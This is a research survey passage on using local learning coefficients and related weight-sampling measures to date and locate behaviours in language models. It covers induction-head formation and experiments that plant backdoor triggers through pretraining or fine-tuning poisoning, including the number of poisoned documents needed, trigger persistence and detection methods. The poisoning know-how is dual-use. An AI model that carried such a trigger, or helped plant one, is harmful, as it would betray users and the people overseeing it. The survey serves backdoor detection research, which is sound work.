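Adjusting only the step size is safer than adjusting nβ or γ, because nβ and γ define the localized posterior, whereas the step size affects how accurately SGLD samples it. The preconditioned sampler that Elliott and colleagues used adjusts the step size automatically for each weight. They also point out that estimates for models trained with different settings are directly comparable if the estimates use the same loss function. For a trigger, that means using the same mixture of triggered and clean text at every checkpoint and in both the poisoned run and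 its twin.

An experimenter can also compute the whole curve at several fixed values of γ/nβ and see whether a turning point stays at the same step. For their curvature count, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the settings fixed during each period when the curvatures are fairly stable and changing them only between periods. This would be risky for a planted trigger, because the curvature of the triggered loss is likely to change most while the network is learning the trigger. The settings would change at the same time, and a jump in the curve caused by the new settings could be mistaken for trigger acquisition.

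## Observations of attention heads during language-model training

At ICLR 2025, Wang and colleagues presented restricted LLC curves for the attention heads of a small language model that learned only from ordinary text. Nobody has published such curves for a planted trigger, and this study is the closest existing use of both restrictions. The network has 16 heads in two layers and no feed-forward blocks, and it trained on batches of 100 texts from the Pile, a large public text collection. Head 1:7 is head 7 of layer 1, counting both from zero.

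Most of these heads are either multigram heads or induction heads. Multigram heads predict common sequences of tokens, with or without gaps, such as "plenty of room" or "prevent … from", and must memorise each sequence separately. Induction heads apply a general rule. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head predicts B, even if the pair never appeared in the training data. It depends on a previous-token head in the layer before it, which attaches to each token a record of the preceding token. The induction head attends to a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token there.

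In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found that the whole network learned in five stages during the same training run.

| Stage | Approximate steps | What the network learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM1 | 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Multigrams |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
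| LM4 | 8,500–17,500 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,500–50,000 | Little that is new, as training converges |

To find out what each head does, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over the dataset, a method called mean ablation. They collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most and sorted them by pattern, partly automatically and partly by hand. At the end of training, they counted two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7), two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, and eleven multigram heads, three of which specialise in matching brackets and similar pairs.

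### Sorting heads by their curves

The weight-restricted curves of the heads look alike early in training and then diverge. Wang and colleagues ran four clustering algorithms on the curves without providing the head types. In layer 1, the algorithms consistently separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. In layer 0, they first grouped the previous-token and current-token heads with one unusual multigram head, 0:0, and then split that group in different ways.

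The result rests on only sixteen curves, and picking two of the eight heads in layer 1 at random would find the induction pair one time in 28. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by eye, because the standard measures of cluster quality did not work well with eight curves per layer. The result is still encouraging for finding where a network stores a behaviour, since heads with the same function developed in similar ways.

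Multigram heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have a higher final coefficient. A multigram head might memorise a trigger as just one more sequence, which would barely change its coefficient on general text.

Heads 1:6 and 1:7 have nearly identical final coefficients on the Pile, but when the data is also restricted to computer code, the coefficient of 1:6 is clearly higher. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 had specialised in repeated patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and found that the predictions that worsened most included more punctuation and special characters for 1:6 than for 1:7. A trigger experiment would need to find the same kind of contrast, between components whose coefficients are similar on clean data but differ on triggered data.

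Changing the data without restricting the weights was much less informative. The researchers computed whole-model curves on children's stories, encyclopaedia articles, scientific abstracts, several human languages and several programming languages. Apart from the code curves, most had nearly the same shape as the original curve but were shifted up or down. Small differences in where the stages began and ended may have come from the change in nβ. Using whole documents that contain a trigger would probably also just shift the curve, because most of their tokens are ordinary text.

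Better-chosen data can make a whole-model LLC estimate more useful. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied transformers that judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. Some had learned to check the nesting, while others only counted opening and closing brackets. Both methods gave perfect answers on the training data, and ordinary test data could not separate them. On data enriched with almost-nested sequences, the LLC rose substantially for the networks that checked nesting and hardly changed for those that counted. But a second dataset, designed to raise the LLC of the counting networks, lowered it for all the networks.

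### Dating the two induction heads

The code-restricted curves also suggest that the two induction heads formed at different times. The curve for 1:7 reaches its inflection point and its peak several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6 does.

Wang and colleagues checked this order with the in-context learning score, which is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. The score falls as the network learns to use earlier text. With 1:7 ablated, most of the remaining fall should be due to 1:6, and that fall coincided with the peak in the curve for 1:6. With 1:6 ablated, the fall coincided with the peak in the curve for 1:7. When the researchers let the weights of both heads vary together, the joint curve peaked as the score without ablation finished falling.

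This is the best available evidence that restricted LLC curves can show when a mechanism forms. But the peaks coincide with the end of the behavioural change, so they give no early warning of it, and a peak can only be recognised after the curve turns down. The ablated scores also give the same order with less computation. For a planted trigger, a result like this would mainly help by linking the onset of the behaviour to a component.

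Other measurements of the same network did detect earlier changes. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of dating the induction circuit, meaning the induction heads and the earlier heads that supply them. The in-context learning score and the heads' attention patterns changed mostly during LM4, after step 8,500. A composition score, which uses only the weights to measure how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes, began rising around step 2,000. A susceptibility, which uses sampling to measure how a component's contribution to the loss responds to a change in the data, also began rising around then.

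The induction circuit therefore began to form thousands of steps before most of the visible change in behaviour. There might be a similar gap between when a network starts to learn a trigger and when the trigger begins to affect its behaviour. The composition score doesn't require a sampler, but the experimenter has to know which heads to compare. The score also cannot detect a mechanism that doesn't depend on one head reading another's output.

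### Moving the onset

The order in which events occur during training does not establish what caused what. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the ability developed because the circuit formed. The survey contrasts this with a 2022 experiment by Olsson and colleagues, who changed the attention mechanism so that a single layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

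Wang and Murfet instead moved the onset by reweighting the training data. They used the architecture from the attention-head study, multiplied the training loss on tokens that strongly engage the induction circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. Induction heads almost never formed with a weight of 0, but formed earlier and became stronger with weights of 2 and 4. Models with a weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

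These 16 models are the closest existing equivalent to a trigger whose onset the experimenter controls. Wang and Murfet tracked the circuit with attention patterns and susceptibilities, not restricted LLC curves. Computing those curves for the same models would be a fairly direct test of whether the peaks move with the onset. The experiment also suggests that the amount of relevant data can affect how many heads share a behaviour, so more poisoned documents might make the network learn a trigger sooner and also spread it over more components.

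### A circuit that the curves helped to find

In the examples so far, the researchers already knew or could easily check what the heads did. Wang and colleagues also used restricted curves to look for a mechanism nobody had described. They suspected that around stage LM3 the heads in the two layers would begin to cooperate on complicated multigrams, displacing simpler ones.

To test this, they measured the loss against the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can predict simple multigrams but cannot coordinate heads across layers. During LM3, the restricted coefficients fell for the multigram heads in layer 0 and rose for the heads in layer 1. The drop in layer 0 was surprising because ablation indicated that those heads predicted multigrams throughout training.

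At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped predict fragments of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, it mattered mostly for brackets, as did head 1:5 in the next layer. This suggested that 0:7 and the other multigram heads in layer 0 had started to supply information to layer 1.

An intervention supported the idea. The researchers ablated the multigram heads in layer 0 but let the change affect only the input of head 1:5. On sentences with nested brackets, the ablation raised the loss, starting at about the time expected from the curves. On sentences without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. The composition scores between the multigram heads in the two layers also rose together during LM4.

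Here the restricted curves led to a hypothesis that other methods could test, which is probably their most useful role in a search for a trigger. The curves alone did not establish the circuit, because a fall in a head's coefficient could mean that the head had lost information, taken on a different role or moved to a region where the sampler behaved differently. The ablations were needed to distinguish between these explanations.

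The change in 0:7 also shows that a head's label may not describe its role earlier in training. The researchers named the heads after their roles at the end of training, but the two previous-token heads also seem to have started out predicting multigrams. Completing phrases such as "years ago" moved from head 0:0 to head 1:0. If a trigger moved in this way, searching only the heads that carry it at the end could miss where it first formed.

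### Three more training runs

Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture with three other random seeds. Two of the four networks had two induction heads and two previous-token heads, and the other two had one of each. The clusters fitted to the first run assigned most heads in the new runs to the right types, with some mistakes in layer 0. This is stronger evidence than the original clustering, because the researchers had not fitted the clusters to the new curves.

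In some runs, the LM3 stage was missing and the whole-model LLC did not fall at that point, but the coefficients of the multigram heads began falling after LM2 in every run. The curves for individual heads were therefore more consistent in this respect than the curve for the whole network. An experimenter who compared a poisoned network with a clean one trained from a different seed could mistake a missing LM3 for an effect of the poison.

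The position of each head also depends on the seed. The induction heads were 1:6 and 1:7 in the first run, 1:0 in the second, 1:6 in the third, and 1:1 and 1:3 in the fourth. A head-by-head comparison therefore makes sense only if the clean twin starts from the same initial weights as the poisoned network. The staggered formation is harder to replicate, because it requires two induction heads and only one of the three new runs had two. The published check with ablated scores covers only the first run.

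Baker and colleagues used a different method, which found the induction circuit in all four runs. They measured each head's susceptibility to thousands of individual tokens and looked for the main patterns of variation. The strongest pattern was nearly uniform across heads and reflected how the network divides text into words. The second strongest separated the heads in the induction circuit from the rest, but it accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in layer 0 and 0.4% in layer 1. Even a frequent and well-understood circuit can thus account for very little of what a sampling method measures.

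### Comparison with simpler measurements

Wang and colleagues compared their curves with three kinds of ablation and with measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The trace of the Hessian is the total curvature over all directions. For the ablations, they replaced a head's output with zero, its average, or its output on a different text (resampling), and measured the rise in loss.

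| Measurement | What it detected | Where it fell short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hessian trace, whole model | Two of the stage boundaries, LM1–LM2 and LM3–LM4 | Missed LM2–LM3 and kept rising after LM4 |
| Hessian trace, single heads | Previous-token heads, the current-token head and induction head 1:7 | Did not clearly separate 1:6 from the multigram heads; very noisy on code |
| Hessian rank, whole model | No clear stages | Depended heavily on the chosen threshold |
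| Ablation, single heads | Previous-token heads, the current-token head, 1:7 and the unusual early role of 0:0 | Separated 1:6 less clearly |

The trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to its weights, gave roughly the same whole-model curve as the Hessian trace, but with more noise.

The Hessian trace was easier to compute reliably than the LLC because its results hardly depended on the two settings the researchers had to choose. Ablation took less computation and showed more clearly that head 0:0 behaved differently from other multigram heads for much of training. By the end of training, resampling ablation and the Hessian trace both ranked the heads in almost the same order as the restricted LLC.

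An experimenter who only wants to rank heads in a finished network may therefore gain little from LLC estimates. In this study, the advantages of these estimates were clearer turning points, the separation of head 1:6 from the multigram heads, and more readable curves on code. The more readable curves matter most for triggers, because this advantage depends on restricting the data. However, the researchers suspect that their method may have caused some of the noise in the code-based Hessian trace, since some earlier runs with less computation were less noisy.

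They consider the agreement between the LLC and the Hessian trace meaningful because the two are calculated so differently. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the LLC estimate uses losses and gradients at many nearby points, so the two are unlikely to share numerical errors. But for a bowl-shaped loss, both depend only on the curvatures, so some agreement is unavoidable.

The same reasoning might explain why the trace keeps climbing after LM4 while the LLC levels off. If the curvature in one direction rises from 100 to 400, that direction's contribution to the trace quadruples, but at the study's settings its contribution to an accurately sampled LLC estimate rises only from 0.47 to 0.49. The difference could therefore arise even if the only change is that steep directions are getting steeper.

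### How induction differs from a trigger

Induction is useful in almost any text that repeats names or phrases, so examples of it occur throughout training. A trigger is much rarer. The training run covered about 5 million texts, so 250 poisoned documents would make up one text in 20,000. If they were spread evenly, one would appear every 200 steps. The gap between the two induction heads was several thousand steps, and 3,000 steps would include only 15 poisoned documents.

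The frequency also affects the size of the signal. An induction head has to handle any repeated pair of tokens, which probably constrains many of its weights. A trigger that always leads to gibberish may need only slight changes in several heads that already do something else. In the Latin-phrase backdoor, no early head had much effect by itself, which illustrates how hard such changes could be to detect one head at a time.

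Code is also easier evaluation data than triggered text. Most predictions in a program don't depend on induction, so learning it changes the average loss only moderately. If adjusting a single head could lower the average loss on code by at most 0.1, the head's estimate at nβ = 30 could not fall below −3, and contributions from the head's other weights could easily hide the effect. In the earlier example of learning a trigger, the limit was −150. The smooth curves for induction heads therefore don't guarantee similar curves for a trigger.

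Nobody had planted the induction heads, so the researchers inferred each head's type from its behaviour and had no independent record of when it formed. They also used mean ablation both to classify the heads and to check the formation dates of the two induction heads. The ablation results do not depend on the sampler, but if ablation misrepresents a head's role, that could affect both the classification and the date check.

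### Models with a billion parameters

Later work on larger models suggests that the changing roles of heads are a general problem. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, screened every head in three language models in the billion-parameter class at several points in training. When the induction circuit first formed, it overlapped with the final circuit by only about a third, on the measure that Lasnier and colleagues used for language triggers.

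Some of the early induction heads became attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text, and ablation indicated that they no longer contributed to induction. Others began attending to earlier copies of the current token. These no longer passed the screen for induction heads, but the network's performance on the task still depended on them. Classifying heads only by their attention patterns would therefore have missed part of the working circuit.

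Earlier work had estimated LLCs in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but only for whole models or for components whose roles nobody had established independently. The most relevant test at this scale is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), which first used interventions to identify a five-stage bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B. It then measured the geometry of all 144 heads and feed-forward blocks at the model's 154 public checkpoints.

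Their loss uses the checkpoint's own predictions on bracket sequences as the target, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. They calculated the curvatures of this loss for each component. These curvatures determine the bowl-shaped part of the LLC estimate at every loss weight, so that part requires no sampling.

Changes in a component's total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect. Much of this correlation came from a model-wide trend, so it does not show that curvature can identify the right component. The sensitivity of the predictions to the strength of a component's output was more specific to individual components, as was a count of constrained directions, which the LLC estimate approaches at a high loss weight. Across all components, the count followed changes in causal effect, but did not follow the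 growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

Pythia-1B learns bracket matching gradually, and by the end of training it still chooses the right closing bracket only 59.5% of the time. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how well these measures would identify when a sudden change happens. But Ji and colleagues also found that the curvature from changing two components together tracked how their effects combined when both were ablated. This supports measuring components jointly when a trigger may depend on more than one.

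The study also found a problem with the usual sampler, SGLD, at this scale. With standard localization, SGLD moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. When the researchers strengthened the localization enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only the localization term and contained almost no information about the loss.

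## Experiments that plant triggers during training

In poisoning experiments, researchers know when the relevant examples entered training, which Wang and colleagues did not know for the induction heads. None of the experiments below estimated a learning coefficient, but they show much about when a trigger takes effect and something about where in the network it does so.

### Number, share and contrast

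*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), the first pretraining study, described poisoning as a share of the data. It covered models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. A gibberish trigger survived later chat training when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the tokens, and even at 0.001%. But because every model was trained on the same amount of data, cutting the share tenfold also cut the number of poisoned examples tenfold, so the study could not separate the two effects. It also measured success mainly after chat training, so it does not show when the models learned the trigger.

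Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight setups with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant the trigger and 100 were not, although 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

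The backdoors also took effect at similar stages of training across model sizes, most clearly with 500 documents. But a model of any size that has seen half of its 500 documents is also halfway through its training schedule, so either fact could explain the timing. In a second, more informative set of runs, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an openly published 6.9-billion-parameter model, from its midpoint and planted a trigger that switches English to German. Although the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

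However, "after 200 documents" in one experiment may not correspond to the same stage of learning in another. When poisoned examples filled more of each batch, the model needed more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and putting the examples into fewer batches reduces the number of steps. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a sixteenfold cut in the learning rate also more than quadrupled the number of examples required.

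Adding clean data can help a model learn a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written all the lists for a user called Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Extra training steps on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

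They propose that because the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, training on that data alone doesn't push the model to tie the trait to the name. The clean lists supply the contrast. Training still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. If something similar happens in pretraining, when the model starts to learn the trigger could depend on when the contrasting clean text arrives as well as on when the poisoned text does.

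### Measuring the behaviour

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so the tokens in a text with a perplexity of 100 have a typical probability of 1%. Zhang and colleagues scored each response with a separate language model, called it gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100, and reported the share of gibberish responses. Souly and colleagues instead applied their threshold, a rise of 50, to an average over texts.

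In the successful runs, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training, so the exact threshold hardly affects whether a run counts as having a backdoor, but it can affect when the backdoor appears to start. If the perplexity of ordinary text changes during training, the same threshold requires a different change in the network's behaviour. A rise from 10 to 60 adds 1.8 to the average negative log probability, while a rise from 30 to 80 adds only 1.0. A minority of texts can also push the average over the threshold. If perplexity rises by 1,000 on one excerpt in ten and stays the same on the others, the average rises by 100.

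For the German trigger, Souly and colleagues used three simpler percentages:

- **Attack success rate:** how often the model switches language when the trigger is present.
- **Clean accuracy:** how often it does not switch when there is no trigger.
- **Near-trigger accuracy:** how often it does not switch when the prompt contains a similar but different phrase.

A model that had merely started to write more German would score high on attack success but low on clean accuracy. One that responded to any odd phrase would score low on near-trigger accuracy. In the runs that mixed clean and poisoned examples, attack success reached nearly 100% without lowering clean or near-trigger accuracy. When the researchers used batches containing only poisoned examples, clean accuracy stayed high but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, then recovered quickly once they returned to clean training. The network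 apparently responded to too broad a pattern at first and became more selective later.

This complicates the use of near-trigger data as a control for restricted LLC estimates, because a phrase that is inert at the end of training may not be inert at onset. Some similar phrases are never inert. In the Latin-phrase backdoor, Kulumba and colleagues found that four of the five reorderings of the three words still switched the output to French at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, did so 70% of the time. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of a trigger on fine-tuned models. A single token of the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters. An experimenter therefore has to test the near-trigger phrases at every checkpoint.

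### Four dates

"When the network learned the trigger" can mean several things, and existing experiments cover them unevenly.

| Date | Definition | Existing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First exposure | First training step that includes a planted example | Known from the order of the data |
| First measurable loss change | First checkpoint where the loss on triggered text differs from the clean twin's by more than the noise | The pretraining studies above report behaviour instead |
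| Behavioural onset | First checkpoint past a threshold fixed in advance | Measured in several studies |
| Loss of the behaviour | First later checkpoint from which the measure stays below the threshold | Measured in a few runs |

With 250 documents scattered at random, the first one appears on average 0.4% of the way through training. Since 100 documents over a whole run were not enough to produce the triggered behaviour, it begins long after the first exposure, and the exposures in between have no apparent effect.

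The loss probably changes during that stretch. Suppose a model first gives the first German word after the trigger a probability of one in a million, and training raises this to 1%. The loss on that word falls from 13.8 to 4.6, but the model switches language in only one sample in a hundred. Raising the probability to 90% brings the loss to 0.1. Two thirds of the fall in the loss would therefore come before the attack success rate reached 1%. A test on 300 prompts could miss a rate that low, since zero switches would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. An LLC curve that turned before behavioural onset would be less impressive if the triggered loss had already fallen by then.

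For a gibberish trigger, the loss on triggered gibberish should rise as the network learns ordinary language, then fall as it learns the trigger. A network can't predict random tokens, so the best it can do is give every token the same probability, which means a loss of 12.2 with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. An untrained network already spreads its predictions roughly evenly, so it starts near this minimum. The initial rise would have nothing to do with the trigger, which is why the definition in the table compares the poisoned run with its clean twin.

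*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) assumes that the gradient from poisoned examples grows, peaks when the network is learning the association fastest, and shrinks once the loss on triggered inputs is small. The assumption is about fine-tuning across many participants and was not measured in pretraining, but it matches the toy models, in which the gradient can account for much of a restricted estimate during learning.

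A model can start responding to a planted trigger abruptly. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) tracked backdoors that pass from a teacher model to a student model during training. In all four teacher-student pairs, the backdoor's success rate stayed near zero for a long time, rose quickly and then levelled off. The timing varied between random seeds, and widely spaced evaluations could miss the rise.

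Souly and colleagues produced an even faster rise by training Pythia on nothing but poisoned batches. From each of three starting points in its training, the model reached a high success rate after four batches. The curve they fitted to the Pythia results, if read as a function of poisoned batches, gives success rates of about 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. Pythia's 154 public checkpoints are more than 900 steps apart on average, so learning this fast would start and finish between two of them. Mixing in clean data, as in realistic training, would slow the learning, but an experimenter would still want to save checkpoints far more often around the expected onset.

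The choice of test can make a planted behaviour seem to be learned later than it was. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a behaviour planted in pretraining that rarely appeared until clean fine-tuning taught the models the chat format used in the test. Models pretrained without the planted text never showed the behaviour, so the poisoned models must have learned something relevant before the test could detect it. The paper's main measure counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the behaviour. A model that produces it in 2% of attempts would score 48% on that measure, so the number of attempts also has to be fixed in advance.

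A network usually loses the planted behaviour more slowly than it learns it. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate fell gradually, in one run roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Because they compared only three mixtures, they drew no general rule. Fine-tuning aimed at the behaviour worked much faster. After 250 steps of training on German questions with English answers, the success rate was close to zero.

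A backdoor that no longer affects behaviour may still leave traces in the weights, so the mechanism may outlast the behaviour. The decay still provides a second test of a restricted LLC curve. If the curve rises because the model is learning the trigger, it should also change as clean training weakens the model's response to the trigger.

### A partly known location

In the pretraining experiments, the trigger could form anywhere in the network. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) restricted the location in advance. They fine-tuned existing language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside each chosen weight matrix. The adapter passes its input through a narrow layer of units called latents. In their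 version, TopKLoRA, only the most active latents contribute for each token, for example 8 out of 64.

The researchers trained the models to repeat a hostile phrase when the prompt carried one tag and to answer normally when it carried another. The adapters covered one layer, nine neighbouring layers or all layers. Each model produced the phrase on at least 94% of triggered prompts and at most 0.5% of clean ones. The researchers then searched for a circuit, which they defined as a set of latents. Switching off the circuit had to eliminate the behaviour, and switching off the rest of the adapter had to leave it essentially intact.

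For the model called gemma-2-2b, the median circuit took up the following share of the adapter's latents:

| Layers with adapters | Ordinary LoRA | TopKLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 89% | 22% |
| Nine | 69% | 7% |
| All 26 | 41% | 3% |

The circuit varies in size from most of the adapter to a small fraction of it, even though the base model, training examples and behaviour are the same throughout. How compactly a network stores a trigger therefore depends on the training method as well as the trigger. Ordinary pretraining has no rule limiting the number of active units, so the large circuits from ordinary LoRA may be the better guide to what a head-by-head search would have to find.

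The circuits were not unique either. When the researchers searched the single-layer TopKLoRA models in several orders, they kept sets of latents that overlapped by only 7 to 23% and shared a core of three to nine. A ranking of components by restricted LLC could disagree with one of these circuits and still be reasonable.

For a stricter test, the researchers let triggered examples update only the first few latents of each adapter, which they call the planted set, while clean examples could update every latent. Switching off the planted set eliminated the behaviour on all 4,000 test prompts, so the behaviour depended on that set. But keeping only the planted set reproduced the behaviour in just 2 of the 11 models. In all 11, a smaller group within the planted set produced the behaviour by itself. Adding more planted latents to that group, with the rest of the adapter still off, suppressed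 the behaviour.

The circuit search mostly recovered the planted set when that set was large. With eight planted latents per adapter, a median of 98% of the circuit lay inside the set, compared with 12.5% by chance. With one or two, the figure was about 40%, still far above chance. Nobody has run restricted LLC estimates on these models, though the models would be a natural benchmark for such estimates.

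The researchers also trained clean versions of the unrestricted models. The poisoned models followed ordinary instructions as well as the clean ones did. After the researchers switched off the trigger's circuit, the nine-layer models stayed within 0.1 points of their clean versions on a five-point scale, while the single-layer models fell 1.1 points below theirs on one set of instructions. In the single-layer models, the circuit evidently included much of what the adapter had learned about following instructions. All these results come from finished, fine-tuned models, so they show where the trigger's circuit is but not when it formed.

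### Where weights change and where the behaviour happens

Putting the adapter in one layer confines the weight changes to that layer, but the behaviour also depends on other layers. The frozen layers before the adapter have to carry information about the tag, and the frozen layers after it have to turn the adapter's signal into words.

A restricted LLC can confuse the two. Suppose a frozen weight a = 1 carries the tag forward and a trainable weight b turns it into a response of size ab. Training moves b from 0 to 1. If the target is the checkpoint's own response, the coefficients are:

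| Weight free to vary | Before learning, b = 0 | After learning, b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, which training never changed | 0 | 1/2 |
| b, which training changed | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Before learning, changing the frozen weight a has no effect because the trained weight b blocks the signal. After learning, changing a alters the response. The coefficient of a rises while that of b stays the same, so an experimenter who looked for the component with the rising curve would pick the one that had learned nothing. The coefficient rises because the behaviour now depends on a, even though a itself has not changed. Subtracting the clean twin's weights from the poisoned model's is a simpler way to find where the weights changed.

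A network's activity on triggered prompts is evidence of how it processes the trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the real trigger with fake Latin phrases of the same length in the Gaperon models, and found that the models combined information about the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. The models learned these triggers during pretraining, and *Gaperon* (2025) reports that each poisoned sample appeared only once. The largest model still responded to the trigger about 99% of the time.

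Bullwinkel and colleagues found a different signature in fine-tuned models when the trigger came before the prompt. The trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the prompt's tokens attended little to them, so a plot of the attention weights shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The pattern was clear when the planted behaviour was a fixed phrase and weaker when it was insecure code, which still has to fit the prompt. The trigger also made the output more predictable, though a gibberish trigger should make it less predictable.

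They built a scanner that combined these signs with the models' tendency to reproduce memorised poisoned examples. It detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-phrase backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models, but these results do not show how much the attention pattern contributed. The pattern also reveals little about individual heads. The published example averages over all 256 heads in eight layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. If a single head directed all its attention from the prompt to the trigger, the average would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points, so the heads that pass on the trigger's signal could be almost invisible in the plot.

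## Related weight-sampling measurements, including on backdoored models

An SGLD run can record the loss on each of many texts at every draw. An LLC estimate uses only the average of these losses, but researchers have also used the way they rise and fall together across draws to detect triggered inputs in backdoored networks. Nobody has done this with restricted LLCs.

### Covariances from the same samples

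Suppose the losses on two texts both alternate between 1 and 3 from one weight sample to the next. Each loss averages 2, but their covariance is 1 if they rise and fall together and −1 if one rises whenever the other falls. A positive covariance suggests that the texts depend on some of the same weights, because a change to the weights that worsens one prediction also worsens the other.

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) of text i on text j is

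BIF(i, j) = −Cov[ ℓᵢ(w), ℓⱼ(w) ]

Here ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on text i, and the weights w are sampled from the localized posterior. The BIF is also the rate at which the average loss on text j changes as text i counts slightly more towards the loss that defines the posterior. A negative BIF therefore means that emphasizing text i should lower the loss on text j. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses gives a correlation, which does not depend on the scale of the losses.

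A susceptibility measures how a component responds to a change in the data. Baker and colleagues vary only the weights of a component C and record φ_C, the rise in the ordinary training loss L above its value at the checkpoint. If L′ is the loss on another dataset, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[ φ_C(w), L′(w) − L(w) ]

They also calculate it for single tokens by replacing L′ with the loss on one prediction. A token's value can depend on its context. For one head, the values for "to" formed two separate groups, one for the English word and one for "to" as part of a mathematical typesetting command. A trigger likewise changes how a network treats the tokens around it.

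Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the restricted LLC as the data shift. The correspondence is loose because changing the data for a restricted LLC changes both the weights the sampler visits and the loss the program averages, whereas the susceptibility includes only the change in the weights.

| | Restricted LLC | BIF | Susceptibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
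| Data used for sampling | The chosen data | Ordinary data | Ordinary data |
| Weights that vary | One component | Usually all | One component, plus a run with all |
| Loss at the checkpoint | Required | Not required | Required |
| Cost of another dataset | New chains | Forward passes | Forward passes |
| Result | One number per component and dataset | One number per pair of texts | One number per component and text or dataset |

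The susceptibility is a covariance, so subtracting a constant such as the checkpoint's loss should not change it. But the practical estimator combines averages from two runs, one where only the component's weights can vary and one where all the weights can, so the constant doesn't cancel exactly.

### Detecting triggered inputs

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used loss correlations to judge whether a network's response to an input came from a backdoor. Their method requires the trained weights and a set of clean inputs that the network is known to handle normally, but neither the training data nor any knowledge of the trigger:

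1. Split the clean inputs into a sampling set and a trusted set.
2. Run one SGLD chain from the trained weights, using only the sampling set to move them.
3. At each draw, record the loss on every trusted input and every test input. The target is the output that the network gave before the weights moved.
4. Correlate the losses on each test input with the losses on each trusted input.
5. Average the correlations and flag test inputs with a low average.

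They tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, with 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The defence score is

½ · [ 1 + (fall in attack success) − (fall in clean accuracy) ]

so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version that judges each image separately averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. This version compares test images with each trusted class and also penalises differences in the mean and variance of the losses. Plain average correlation scored 0.89. A version that also compared the test images with one another reached 0.97.

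These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers gave each input detector, including the rival ones, the threshold that maximised its score. A defender could not choose thresholds this way without knowing which images were triggered.

The advantage nearly disappeared when only 0.1% of the images were poisoned. The best version for single images scored 0.63, and the strongest rival scored 0.59. Part of the decline may come from the scoring method, since a backdoor that works on only half of triggered images limits any defence to a score of 0.75.

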